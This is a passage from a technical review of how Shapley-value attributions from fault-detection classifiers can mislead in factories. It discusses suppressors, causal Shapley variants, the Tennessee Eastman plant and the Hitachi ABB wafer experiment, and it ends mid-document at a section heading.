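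Suppose the machine's own heating averages 45 degrees and the air temperature averages 20 °C. On a warm day the machine is at 85 °C and the air is at 35 °C, so the machine's own heating is 50 degrees, 5 above average. The marginal attributions are 20 for machine temperature and −15 for air temperature. An engineer could easily mistake the −15 for evidence that hot weather protects the machine. *cc-Shapley* (2026) has a similar example about diabetes, in which carbohydrate intake gets negative attributions, as though a large meal made the disease less likely.

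Conditional attribution reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the machine's own heating and the air temperature are normally distributed with standard deviations of 5 and 10 degrees, the conditional attributions for this day are 4.5 for the machine temperature and 0.5 for the air temperature. In a global ranking by average size of attribution, the air temperature still scores 71% as high as the machine temperature, compared with 89% under marginal attribution.

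Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, prove the same thing for a classifier. Their first variable contains the class signal plus noise, and their second contains only noise that correlates with the noise in the first. The best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

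where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two noises and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. With $\rho=0.8$ and $\sigma_1$ three times $\sigma_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative variable's. Both the marginal and the conditional Shapley values of the suppressor are nonzero whenever the noises correlate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found in a benchmark with known answers that many popular explanation methods perform poorly when suppressors are present.

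An attribution depends on how much a variable varies as well as on its weight, so a large weight alone does not make a suppressor rank first. In the machine example, air temperature always ranks below machine temperature. But suppose the machine has two identical thermometers and the score is $0.5x_{1a}+0.5x_{1b}-x_2$. Each thermometer then gets half the average attribution that machine temperature had, while air temperature's stays the same, so air temperature ranks first even though it has nothing to do with the outcome.

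Removing the top variables and retraining does not reveal that air temperature is a suppressor. Machine temperature alone explains only 20% of the variance in the machine's own heating, but the two sensors together determine it completely. Dropping the air sensor therefore makes the predictions much worse, which seems to confirm that air temperature affects the heating.

Whether this credit is a mistake depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the air sensor reads 10 degrees too high, the score falls by 10 and the alarm may fail, so a safety engineer should know that the classifier depends on this sensor. The attribution is a good guide to the effects of such a fault. It is a bad guide to the effects of the weather, because when the factory hall warms by 10 degrees, both readings rise and the score stays the same.

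Suppressors are fairly easy to look for. An analyst can compare the air temperature on days with and without failures, or calculate each variable's covariance with the model's score, as Haufe proposed in earlier work. In this example the covariance is 25 for machine temperature and zero for air temperature. Haufe and colleagues also say that an attribution method is fit for finding causes only if every variable it credits is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property.

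Requiring a variable to be associated with the outcome on its own seems too strict when variables interact. Suppose a fault occurs whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and each is open half of the time, independently of the other. Neither valve's position predicts the fault by itself, yet moving either valve always changes the outcome. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions for later work. An analyst should therefore examine a credited variable with no association of its own more closely, rather than dismiss it automatically.

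### Common causes and consequences

Many top-ranked variables predict the outcome without causing it. For example, a worn cutting tool makes a machine louder and the parts it produces rougher. The noise level from a nearby microphone may then be an excellent predictor of rough parts, but soundproofing the machine would not make any part smoother. The noise is a proxy variable because it shares a cause with the defect.

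Other proxies are consequences of the defect. If station 32 in the Bosch data does reprocessing, as Mangal and Kumar suspect, parts go there because something has already gone wrong with them. A classifier can reasonably use the visit as a warning, but closing the station would not prevent the defects. Consequences may tend to outrank causes, since a cause early in production often acts through several steps and each step adds noise.

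Basu illustrates both kinds with an example in which a genetic variant affects both smoking and lung cancer, and the cancer causes chest pain. A model that uses chest pain might diagnose cancer well, but a painkiller would change the model's output without affecting the cancer.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

The anonymised SECOM and Bosch files are little help in checking such interpretations, so researchers often use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, which removes unreacted material from the liquid product. The usual version records 52 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are flows and valve positions that the control system sets.

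The experimenter can switch on any of 20 faults, such as warmer cooling water, a sticking valve or the loss of a feed. The original documentation does not explain five of them, but researchers know what went wrong and where in the other 15, so they can compare the top-ranked variables with the true source of the fault.

dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, trained three classifiers to detect faults in this plant. They ranked the variables by SHAP, retrained on the top 7, 10, 12 and 15, and preferred the set of ten. The last column below follows from their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faults caught and the share of normal cases passed.

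| Classifier | Variables | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Faults caught | Normal cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 52 | 0.872 | 0.650 | 90% | 41% |
| Neural network | 10 | 0.872 | 0.711 | 89% | 53% |
| XGBoost | 52 | 0.806 | 0.684 | 82% | 55% |
| XGBoost | 10 | 0.780 | 0.719 | 79% | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52 | 0.749 | 0.522 | 77% | 27% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 0.734 | 0.628 | 75% | 51% |

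With a fifth of the variables, the neural network kept its accuracy and raised fewer false alarms. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, also raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more faults and its accuracy fell.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because the figures imply that about 95% of the test cases were faults. A program that always answered "fault" would have an accuracy of about 0.95, better than any of these classifiers, and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The gains in balanced accuracy are therefore more informative, and they suggest that the other 42 variables mostly added noise. But dos Santos and colleagues do not report results for ten variables chosen at random or by a simpler method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing variables with SHAP and how much from having fewer of them.

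### Five causal graphs of the same ten variables

dos Santos and colleagues also make a causal claim. They gave the ten selected variables and the fault label to five causal-discovery algorithms. Such an algorithm looks for patterns of dependence in recorded data and proposes a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. The PC algorithm, for example, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when the two are independent once certain others are known. It then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can.

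SHAP ranked the condenser's cooling-water flow and the stripper's outflow highest. Both appeared as causally significant in all five graphs, which dos Santos and colleagues take to confirm the ranking.

This is much weaker support than it sounds, because the algorithms received only variables that SHAP had selected. The resulting graphs therefore could not show a cause that SHAP had missed. The researchers also built one graph with all 52 variables, but only to show how tangled it was.

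The graphs also differ on which variables lead directly to a fault. The PC graph and one other show the temperature of the water leaving the reactor's cooling system as a direct cause. A third shows the reactor's cooling-water flow, with a weight of 0.8. In a fourth, the stripper's temperature has the strongest direct influence, with a weight of 0.93. None of these variables is among SHAP's top two.

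A more basic problem is that the graphs contain arrows from readings to the fault label, and all of these point the wrong way. In the simulation, the experimenter switches the faults on and the readings change as a result, so no reading can cause the label. This is one of the few things anyone can know for certain about the causal structure of these data.

Feedback makes it hard for these algorithms to do better. In their standard forms, all five assume that no variable can affect itself through other variables, but in a controlled plant the reactor temperature moves the valve, which in turn changes the temperature. The FCI algorithm's graph has a two-headed arrow between the condenser's cooling water and the stripper's outflow. Dos Santos and colleagues interpret this arrow as a control loop, although in FCI's notation it stands for a hidden common cause.

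Good control can also hide a cause in the data. In the earlier example, warm water would heat the reactor if the controller did nothing, but the recorded reactor temperature is always 120 °C. The PC algorithm would find that the water temperature and the reactor temperature are independent and remove the link between them. Leaving out 42 variables is also a problem, because some of them probably affect several of the remaining ten, and the PC algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause.

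### Finding the part of the plant with the fault

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, tested whether the attributions point to the part of the plant where the fault was injected, which is easier to check. Their classifier is a time-series neural network that identifies the specific fault. They explained its decisions with SHAP and with integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a reference case and the real one. They averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began.

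For faults that affect the reactor, both methods mostly highlighted the same three variables: the reactor's temperature, the outlet temperature of its cooling water and the position of its cooling valve. When the plant lost feed A, both methods highlighted the valve for feed A. When pressure fell in the feed C supply pipe, they highlighted the valve for feed C.

One of the reactor faults closely resembles the valve example. The temperature of the incoming cooling water varies at random and is not recorded. On a standardised scale, SHAP gave the reactor temperature 5.74, the cooling valve 4.00 and the outlet temperature 0.65. Unlike in the valve example, the reactor temperature did change, presumably because the controller could not fully compensate. The ranking would lead an engineer to the right place, but all three variables are symptoms of the varying water temperature.

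The same three variables would also appear if the valve were sticking or the heat exchanger had a problem, so the attributions narrow the search to the reactor's cooling system without showing which fault is present. In this study the classifier's output was more specific, since it identified the varying water temperature with 99% accuracy. Attributions would be more valuable for a fault that is not one of the classifier's categories, but their value in that case is harder to test.

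The results were less clear for a fault in the composition of stream 4, which feeds fresh material to the stripper. SHAP pointed to the compressor's work and the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients pointed to the reactor's cooling system. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the variables it identified deviated further from normal operation, and they expect the control system to absorb a disturbance as it spreads. But the size of a deviation is an unreliable guide to the source. In the valve example, the controller held the reactor temperature steady even though the warm water acted on it directly.

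The paper's table lists a SHAP score of −3.19 for the stripper's temperature under this fault, but the paper does not discuss it. This score is larger in magnitude than the 2.28 for the separator's cooling water. Since stream 4 enters the stripper, the stripper's temperature may be the variable closest to the fault. Someone who looked only for positive scores would miss it.

The attributions usually pointed to a plausible part of the plant. Gravanis and colleagues judged plausibility from their knowledge of the process after seeing the results, and did not score it. A stricter test would list the acceptable variables for each fault in advance and count how often one of them ranked first.

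### Adding causal knowledge to the Shapley value

Several researchers have changed the Shapley calculation to account for causal relationships. The simplest change restricts the orders in which variables join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow only orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it implies about later variables, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. Putting effects first instead favours immediate causes over root causes. Either way, the attributions still add up to the total, but the symmetry axiom no longer holds.

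Asymmetric Shapley values use conditional averages and don't need a complete causal graph. Frye and colleagues tested them on a neural network that predicts from census data whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight variables, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later variables. A factory could use the sequence of stations in the same way, since a reading at the last station cannot affect what happened to the part at the first.

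Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function to

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The notation $do(X_S=x_S)$ means that somebody sets these variables to their current values instead of observing them there. A loud machine is evidence of a worn tool, but making the machine loud does not wear out the tool. The substitutes for the absent variables therefore change only if the known variables affect them. The marginal version ignores how the variables affect each other in the plant.

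An analyst has to supply causal knowledge to calculate these values. The software described in *shapr* (2025) requires an order of variables or groups of variables. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups have hidden common causes.

Both methods give one number per variable, so a root cause and the variable it acts through have to share the credit. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) instead assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph. In its example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both wet the pavement. A model then predicts whether the pavement is slippery from sprinkler use and whether the pavement is wet. Marginal attribution gives the season no credit, asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit, and causal Shapley values split the credit between the season and the variables it affects.

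Shapley flow measures how much the score changes when an arrow starts to transmit the current value instead of a reference value, averaged over the permitted orders. In the valve example, the arrows from water to valve and from valve to score would each get 10, because the credit passes along the path undivided. Adding the two numbers would count the same effect twice.

Shapley flow needs a complete causal graph of the inputs, with no loops. With 590 variables, the analyst would have to consider 173,755 pairs. To represent a control loop in such a graph, the analyst would have to treat readings at different times as separate variables, so that the temperature now affects the valve a minute later. With ten time points, 52 variables become 520. Frye and colleagues observe that the full causal model is very rarely known in machine learning, because datasets often have hundreds or thousands of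 variables.

### What a wrong graph does

Suppose the plant installs a sensor for the incoming water, but the classifier still uses only the valve. Faults are rare, so the average score is close to −5, and the Shapley values must add up to about 10 to explain the current score of 5. The table shows how this total is split between water and valve under different assumptions about how they are related.

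| Assumed relation | Marginal (water, valve) | Asymmetric, causes first | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water temperature moves the valve | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Valve changes the water temperature | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Hidden common cause moves both | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Only the assumption that water temperature moves the valve is correct for this plant. An analyst who reverses the causal arrow gives the water temperature no credit, and the attributions look just like the marginal ones. All four assumptions fit the same recorded data and give attributions that add up to 10, so the analyst could not detect the error from the classifier's accuracy or the usual check of the sum. Heskes and colleagues make the same comparison algebraically and argue that causal Shapley values handle the hidden common cause better than asymmetric ones,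 because in that case setting the water temperature would not move the valve.

Asymmetric Shapley values can also differ from ordinary ones when the order is right but the earlier variable has no effect on the later one. Suppose a part fails if exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each is on half of the time. For a failing part, each switch has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If the first switch must be added before the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. Using the order of stations could therefore shift the credit for an interaction to the later station.

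*Causal SHAP* (2025) uses causal discovery to learn the graph from the data, so the analyst does not have to draw it. It was tested on synthetic data with known causal structures and on real datasets. Any error in the learned graph carries over into the attributions, so the five conflicting graphs of the Tennessee Eastman variables are a reason for caution when applying the method to a plant with feedback.

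Even with a correct graph, causal Shapley values can give a suppressor a nonzero attribution. In the warm-day example, where air temperature heats the machine, the values are 12.5 for machine temperature and −7.5 for air temperature. Air temperature is the suppressor, and −7.5 is half of its marginal attribution. Asymmetric Shapley values with air temperature first are 5 for machine temperature and 0 for air temperature, so the simpler method does better here.

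More importantly, all these methods explain the classifier's score. Setting the cooling valve back to 40% would lower the score by 10, and a causal Shapley value can reflect that correctly even while the reactor overheats. Basu notes that the same calculation could explain the real outcome instead of the model's output, but this needs a graph that includes the outcome. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that finding the changes that would produce a desired result generally requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which recorded data alone cannot supply. For a single variable, a factory can often avoid this requirement by deliberately changing the setting and measuring the parts it produces.

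## Testing a ranking by experiment in a semiconductor factory

*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes such a test at Hitachi ABB Power Grids in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The researchers used SHAP to choose two changes to the production of transistor chips. The company then tried both on real wafers, the thin slices of silicon from which it cuts the chips.

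Wafers go through 200 processes in batches of 25, and each wafer yields 62 chips. The factory tests the chips electrically at the end and scraps those that fail, so a failed test does not show which process caused the failure. The company supplied records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 variables from the 200 processes.

The model predicts a batch's yield, the share of its chips that pass, so it is not a classifier. It has no threshold, and its attributions are in units of yield. To keep its real yields confidential, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. On this scale the average was 82.1 and the standard deviation 12.3. Half of the batches scored above 85.5, but about a tenth scored below 65, and the company most wanted to prevent these.

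### Two processes out of 200

Senoner and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 957 batches and tested them on the other 240. The predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 for a rule that always predicts the average yield. The squared errors imply that the model explained about 46% of the variance in yield, so the attributions leave more than half of it unexplained.

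About 99% of the variables had a mean absolute attribution below 0.1. Six of the top ten came from process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon to change its conductivity. To rank the processes, the researchers scored each one by adding up the mean absolute attributions of its variables. Process 25 scored highest, with 4.18 from 63 variables, followed by process 166, an etching step, with 2.30 from 173. Of the 200 processes, 159 scored below 0.1.

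This way of grouping favours processes with many variables, which may have raised the rank of process 166. Only one of its variables was in the top ten. That variable contributed 0.53 to the process's score, and the rest came in small amounts from the other 172. But a random forest trained on the same data ranked the same two processes highest, and its ranking of all the processes had a correlation of 0.93 with the original one.

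### From measurements to machines

The engineers could not act on the ranking directly, because the variables in both processes were measurements that nobody could set. They suggested that the readings might depend on which machine ran the process. Three machines could run process 25 and four could run process 166, so the factory could change the readings by sending wafers to a different machine.

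Senoner and colleagues compared the machines by summing the signed attributions of a process's variables for each batch, then averaging these sums over all the batches that each machine had handled.

| Process | Machine | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | QI613 | −13.40 |
| 25 | QI614 | −11.42 |
| 25 | QI615 | 2.40 |
| 166 | QP211 | −0.86 |
| 166 | QP212 | 1.57 |
| 166 | QP232 | −12.54 |
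| 166 | QP233 | −13.48 |

QI615 and QP212 were the obvious choices. Hitachi ABB confirmed that using them would not create a bottleneck, because the other machines could do other implantation and etching work.

Past records supported the choice. Among the 240 test batches, those processed by both preferred machines had yields averaging 22.7 points higher than the rest. But schedules and machine availability determine which machine handles a batch, so these batches may have differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that conditions in the other 198 processes were not equal.

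### The experiment

Hitachi ABB split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six, or 372 chips per group. All the wafers had the same treatment except in processes 25 and 166, where the company tried every combination of a poor machine and a good one. This is called a 2×2 factorial design, and it gave these normalised yields:

| | Process 166 on QP233 | Process 166 on QP212 |
|---|---|---|
| Process 25 on QI613 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
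| Process 25 on QI615 | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines raised the yield by 47.8 points, and changing only the machine for process 166 achieved almost all of that. Changing the machine for process 25 added 12.4 points when the wafers later went through QP233, but only 0.3 when they went through QP212. A difference of 0.3 points is about one chip in 372 at most, so the experiment provides no evidence that changing the machine for process 25 helps once process 166 uses a good machine.

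The company's production experts then suggested physical reasons for the differences. In process 25, QI613 and QI614 tend to contaminate the wafers with particles that make chips fail, while QI615 contaminates them less. In process 166, one type of machine has a loading mechanism that scratches the wafers and damages chips at four positions, a problem QP212 does not have.

### Why the lower-ranked process had the larger effect

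Process 25 had nearly twice the score of process 166 but a much smaller effect. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor machines in process 25 more often, and a global ranking favours common problems over rare ones. If a poor machine lowers the yield by $\delta$ and handles a share $p$ of the batches, those batches get an attribution of $-(1-p)\delta$ and the others get $p\delta$. The mean absolute attribution is then

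$$p\,(1-p)\,\delta+(1-p)\,p\,\delta=2p(1-p)\,\delta .$$

If the loss is 15 points, a machine that handles 17% of the batches gets a score of 4.2, and one that handles 8.5% gets 2.3. These are close to the two reported scores. Two equally harmful machines could therefore produce this ranking if the factory used one twice as often as the other.

This explains the order of the ranking, but not the size of the measured effects. The difference between two machines' average attributions does not depend on usage in this way, and it predicted almost the same gain in both processes.

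| Change | Gain predicted from attributions | Gain when made alone | Gain when added to the other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 25, QI613 to QI615 | 15.80 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Process 166, QP233 to QP212 | 15.05 | 47.5 | 35.4 |

The model gave a fair estimate for process 25 on its own but underestimated process 166 by a factor of two to three. This may be because the attributions are averages over many batches, while the loader may have scratched these wafers unusually badly. Boosted trees also tend to shrink effects that appear in only a few batches, which may have lowered the estimate.

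The two gains also add up to 59.9 points, 12.1 more than the factory gained by making both changes together. This suggests that some chips failed only when both machines were poor, for example because scratches and particles make each other worse. Senoner and colleagues point out in this context that a damaged chip cannot be restored, but chips fatally damaged in both processes would make the joint gain larger than the sum, since only fixing both processes would save them. The smaller joint gain could also be chance, because each yield comes from six wafers and the paper gives no error bars.

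### How strong the evidence is

The comparison within the batch is strong evidence about process 166. The wafers had the same history apart from the two processes, and QP212 did much better than QP233 with either machine in process 25. Senoner and colleagues report that the company chose the batch at random, but they do not describe how it assigned wafers to groups. If it assigned them by position in the carrier, position could explain some of the difference, though hardly all 35 to 47 points.

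The 24 wafers came from a single batch and shared the same silicon, weeks of production and machine conditions. They therefore count as one observation of anything that changes from batch to batch, and the experiment cannot measure how much the effect varies between batches. In each process, the experiment compared the machines with the lowest and highest average attributions. This makes an effect easier to detect but exaggerates the benefit to a factory that already sends most of its batches through good machines.

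Senoner and colleagues therefore also compared the group that had both changes with the historical average, and report a 21.7% reduction in yield loss. Normalised yield rose from 82.1 to 86.0. But half of all past batches had scored above 85.5, so a typical batch without the changes would have scored about as well. The 21.7% is a reasonable guess at what the factory would gain by avoiding its worst machines, though it is much weaker evidence that the changes work than the comparison within the batch.

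Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another transistor chip, whose yield was low for unknown reasons. The model pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers changed each. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June.

This result covers far more chips, but there was no control group. Anything else that changed that summer, such as maintenance or a new supply of material, could have contributed. A product picked for its low yield may also improve by itself if the low yield was partly bad luck. The significance test ($p<0.001$) makes chance variation between chips an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out another change at the same time.

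### What SHAP contributed

The researchers also tried simpler methods on the original data. A lasso gave a nonzero weight to only one of the 3,614 variables, $x_{302}$ from process 25, which was also the only one whose correlation with yield was above 0.25. The lasso missed process 166, and adding squares and interactions did not help. In a single decision tree, QP233 appeared harmless. For the second product, a lasso with squares and interactions selected nothing.

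These comparisons show that a nonlinear model was useful, but not that Shapley values were necessary. Another importance measure for the same boosted trees, such as the split-based ranking that Mangal and Kumar used on the Bosch data, might have found process 166 too. The robustness checks do not include an even simpler method, a table of average yields by machine for each process, which might well have revealed machines that lowered yield by 13 points.

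Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, criticise the Shapley methods of several studies, including the Hitachi ABB study, for taking little account of the order of the processes and measuring everything against an arbitrary reference point. They instead compare the best final result a wafer could still reach before and after each process, assuming everything downstream goes as well as possible, and blame a process if it lowers that result.

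Their criticism applies to the ranking but not to the experiment, whose result would stand even if the engineers had picked the two processes at random. The critics also explain why a factory needs to narrow the search. The newest chips take more than a thousand process steps, often too many for classical designed experiments, which vary the settings systematically. Even with two machines per process, testing every combination in 200 processes would take $2^{200}$ groups of wafers. Hitachi ABB needed four groups because SHAP had reduced the list to two processes.

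However, a ranking cannot reveal a problem that never varies. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. This harms every product, but the records contain no data from better temperatures, so temperature has no importance in the ranking. Engineers have to vary the temperature deliberately to discover the problem.

### Machines, not variables

The experiment shows that choosing QP212 over QP233 can save many chips, but not that any of the 236 variables in the two processes is a cause. Changing the machine changes the readings along with everything else about the machine.

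The defects the experts named suggest that the top variables mostly indicated which machine had done the work. The factory records particle and scratch counts at some stages, but none of the counts that Senoner and colleagues list is among the top ten variables. Variable $x_{302}$ ranked first and had a correlation of 0.54 with yield. It may respond to the contamination, contribute to it, or simply have a different typical value on QI615. Adjusting QI613 until $x_{302}$ looked normal might therefore achieve nothing.

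Further tests could distinguish these possibilities. The factory could repair the loader on QP233 and see whether the scratches and the losses disappear together, which would test the proposed mechanism without switching machines. For $x_{302}$, engineers would need to find a setting that changes the reading and vary it on one machine. That setting might affect yield in some other way, so they should also change the reading by other means and check whether yield still follows it.

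### Other studies in factories

Few other studies come this close to acting on a SHAP ranking and measuring the result. One is *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hong, Hong and colleagues, 2025), on moulded car parts. It ranks 16 controllable variables by SHAP and calculates a favourable range for each of the main ones. It reports that the defect rate fell from 1.00% to 0.21% with one model and to 0.13% with another.

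Hong and colleagues checked the ranges against their existing test data, without changing the moulding machine's settings. Of the 3,995 products in the data, 971 fell inside the first model's ranges, and 2 of these were defective. For the second model, 3 of 2,317 were defective. At the original defect rate, there would have been about 10 and 23 defects, so products inside the ranges were defective less often. But the difference could be due to a different week, mould or supply of plastic, in which case moving the settings into the ranges would not help.

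The models used to set the ranges were also weak. Each caught 15 of the 40 defects and raised 14 false alarms. Their accuracy was 99.02%, but a program that calls every product normal would make only one more error. In two of the six versions, the ranges contained no products, so there is no evidence about whether defects occur there, although Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that none do.

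Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the settings of an injection moulding machine in *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*. They ran it at 77 combinations of six settings, such as melt temperature and packing time, and weighed the products of 20 cycles at each combination. They then looked at products for which only one setting was away from its middle value. SHAP ranked that setting first in every case except cooling time in the random forest. The alternative method, individual conditional expectation (ICE), varies one input at a time and records how much the prediction changes. ICE always ranked packing time first.

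Muaz and colleagues conclude that SHAP finds the correct cause, but SHAP and ICE measure different things. SHAP compares a product with the average, so a setting at its middle value usually gets little credit. ICE finds the setting that can change the weight most. An operator needs the SHAP result to find out what went wrong, but may need the ICE result to correct the weight. Muaz and colleagues accept that adjusting packing time could restore the weight, but warn that it might spoil other qualities of the product.

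The conditions were also unusually favourable. The six settings were uncorrelated by design, unlike the variables in most plant records. The training and test data both included products from all 77 combinations, so the models never had to predict a new combination. The experimenters grouped runs with similar temperatures to save time, so any slow drift in the machine could look like an effect of temperature.

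Expert opinion is an even less direct test. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) concerns a program that recommends settings for high-pressure grinding rolls. Three specialists found the explanations helpful and accurate in informal feedback, and a formal user study is still to come. Their approval suggests the explanations are clear, but does not show that following the recommendations improves the grinding.

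None of these studies reports a failed attempt to act on a ranking. Such attempts have probably happened, but a factory has little reason to publish them, so the success rate is unknown. The closest result to a published failure is process 25, which ranked first but added only 0.3 points after the factory had changed the machine for process 166.

### A procedure for testing a ranked variable

A test should start with something people can change. If the top variable is a setting, engineers can change it directly. If it is a measurement, they should list what determines it, such as the machine, the material or an earlier setting, and say how each could affect the outcome. Causal graphs like those of dos Santos and colleagues can add candidates, but their five graphs differed too much to replace a trial. Engineers should first simulate any change that is too dangerous to try on the plant, such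 as closing the cooling valve in the earlier reactor example.

The right comparison depends on the experiment's purpose. Comparing the worst machine with the best is a good way to find out whether the choice of machine matters at all. To estimate the benefit of a change, the factory should compare it with usual practice. If there are two candidate changes, it should test all four combinations. Testing the change at process 25 alone would have suggested a gain of 12.4 points, but this gain almost vanished after the other change was made. Settings should also be tested in combination. In Muaz and colleagues' model, raising the packing pressure from 347 to 453 bar added 0.12 g to a product at a melt temperature of 220 °C but only 0.05 g at 247 °C.

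It is also worth making similar changes in a few low-ranked processes. If these changes work as well as those in the top-ranked processes, the ranking has not helped.

Wafers should go to the groups at random, and the people who test the chips should not know which group they came from. The trial also needs several batches. If the gain varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 10 points, the factory would have to split each of a little over 30 batches between the two machines to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. If each batch had to stay on one machine, the factory would need about 95 batches per machine, assuming yields vary as much as they did in Hitachi ABB's records.

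Before the trial, the engineers should write down the smallest gain that would be worth having and the results that would prove them wrong. For Hitachi ABB, with a minimum of 5 points, the list might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| QI615 gives a useful gain over QI613 | Both machines, with process 166 on QP212 | The whole 95% confidence interval for the gain is below 5 points |
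| The loader on QP233 causes the losses | QP233 with and without a repaired loader | The scratches disappear but the losses remain |
| $x_{302}$ affects yield | Two values of a setting that moves $x_{302}$, on one machine | $x_{302}$ moves as planned, but the interval for the change in yield excludes any useful gain |
| The ranking finds good targets | Similar changes in high-ranked and low-ranked processes | The low-ranked changes gain at least as much |

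An interval that includes both zero and 5 points would rule out neither, so the factory would need to test more batches. The engineers should also decide beforehand which other qualities to measure, so that they do not overlook a new defect if yield rises.

If the trial succeeds, the factory can introduce the change on one product or production line at a time, in random order. The products or lines still waiting serve as a control group, which the rollout at Hitachi ABB lacked. It also helps to keep sending an occasional batch through the old route, if this is safe and affordable, because once every batch goes through the same machine, the factory can no longer tell from its records whether that machine is still better.

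## Using attributions to find defects in the wider system

At Hitachi ABB, engineers used the ranking to find machines that contaminated and scratched the wafers. An attribution that makes no physical sense can be just as useful, because a classifier seldom relies on an irrelevant column without a reason. If a serial number ranks first, or a sensor unplugged last month still raises scores, something is probably wrong with a sensor, the software that handles its readings, the labels, the training set-up or the plant itself.

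The engineer's expectation may also be wrong. In the earlier example, the air temperature was unrelated to the machine's own heating, but the classifier needed it to correct another reading. An odd attribution is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not yet prove that there is a defect.

### What each kind of defect looks like

| Defect | Typical sign | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | An identifier, a time stamp or an entry made after the test ranks first | When does the plant record this column? |
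| Failing sensor | The attribution stops varying, or one device's ranking differs from those of identical devices | Does a neighbouring sensor agree? |
| Changed unit or missing-value code | The attribution jumps on one date | Does the raw signal match the classifier's input? |
| Mislabelled case | The explanation makes physical sense, but the label contradicts the prediction | What does a second inspection find? |
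| Drift | A variable that used to reduce the error starts to increase it | When did the trend begin, and for which products? |
| Too little context | Errors cluster where the top-ranked variable has similar values in both classes | Does a longer record separate the classes? |

Data leakage occurs when the inputs contain information that reveals the label in training but will be missing or mean something different in use. Suppose a factory makes 100 batches of 50 parts, and in ten of them half the parts are defective. If the analyst splits the parts at random, nearly every batch has parts in both the training and the test data. The classifier can then learn the ten bad batch numbers and catch almost every defect in the test. It will fail on next month's batches because they have new numbers. The test result looks excellent, but the analyst can spot the problem by seeing the batch number at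 the top of the ranking.

Removing the column and testing on later batches shows how much the classifier depended on it. But the leak may remain, because several slowly changing readings, such as the density of the raw material and the age of the tool, can together identify a batch almost as well as its number. Shapley values then spread the credit over these readings, and none of them looks suspicious.

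Some columns are leaks only for certain purposes. In the Bosch data, a visit to station 32 is a fair input for a classifier that runs at the end of the line, but not for one that should predict failures before the part reaches that station.

A broken sensor can move up a ranking by mean absolute attribution. In the earlier linear example, the score rises by 0.2 in log-odds per degree and the average temperature is 60 °C, so a thermometer stuck at 70 °C gives every machine an attribution of 2. Its mean absolute attribution may well be higher than before it failed, but the spread of its attributions falls to zero. Analysts should therefore plot the spread as well as the mean.

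If a software update starts reporting the same temperature in Fahrenheit, an ordinary 60 °C becomes 140 and gets an attribution of 16. If the update instead records missing readings as −999, each gets an attribution of about −212, enough to suppress any alarm. Such errors are harder to spot with decision trees. A tree treats 140 like any other value above its highest split, so the explanation looks like that of a hot machine. The analyst also needs to keep the background data from before the update, because including the new values would shift the average and make the jump in attribution smaller.

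Wrong labels are difficult to find in the training data because a large model can memorise them. The analyst should therefore explain predictions for cases that the model did not see in training, for example by training on nine tenths of the data, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every case has been predicted. A part labelled "good" is a candidate for re-inspection if it has a high score and the explanation makes sense to a machinist.

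### Too short a view of the signal

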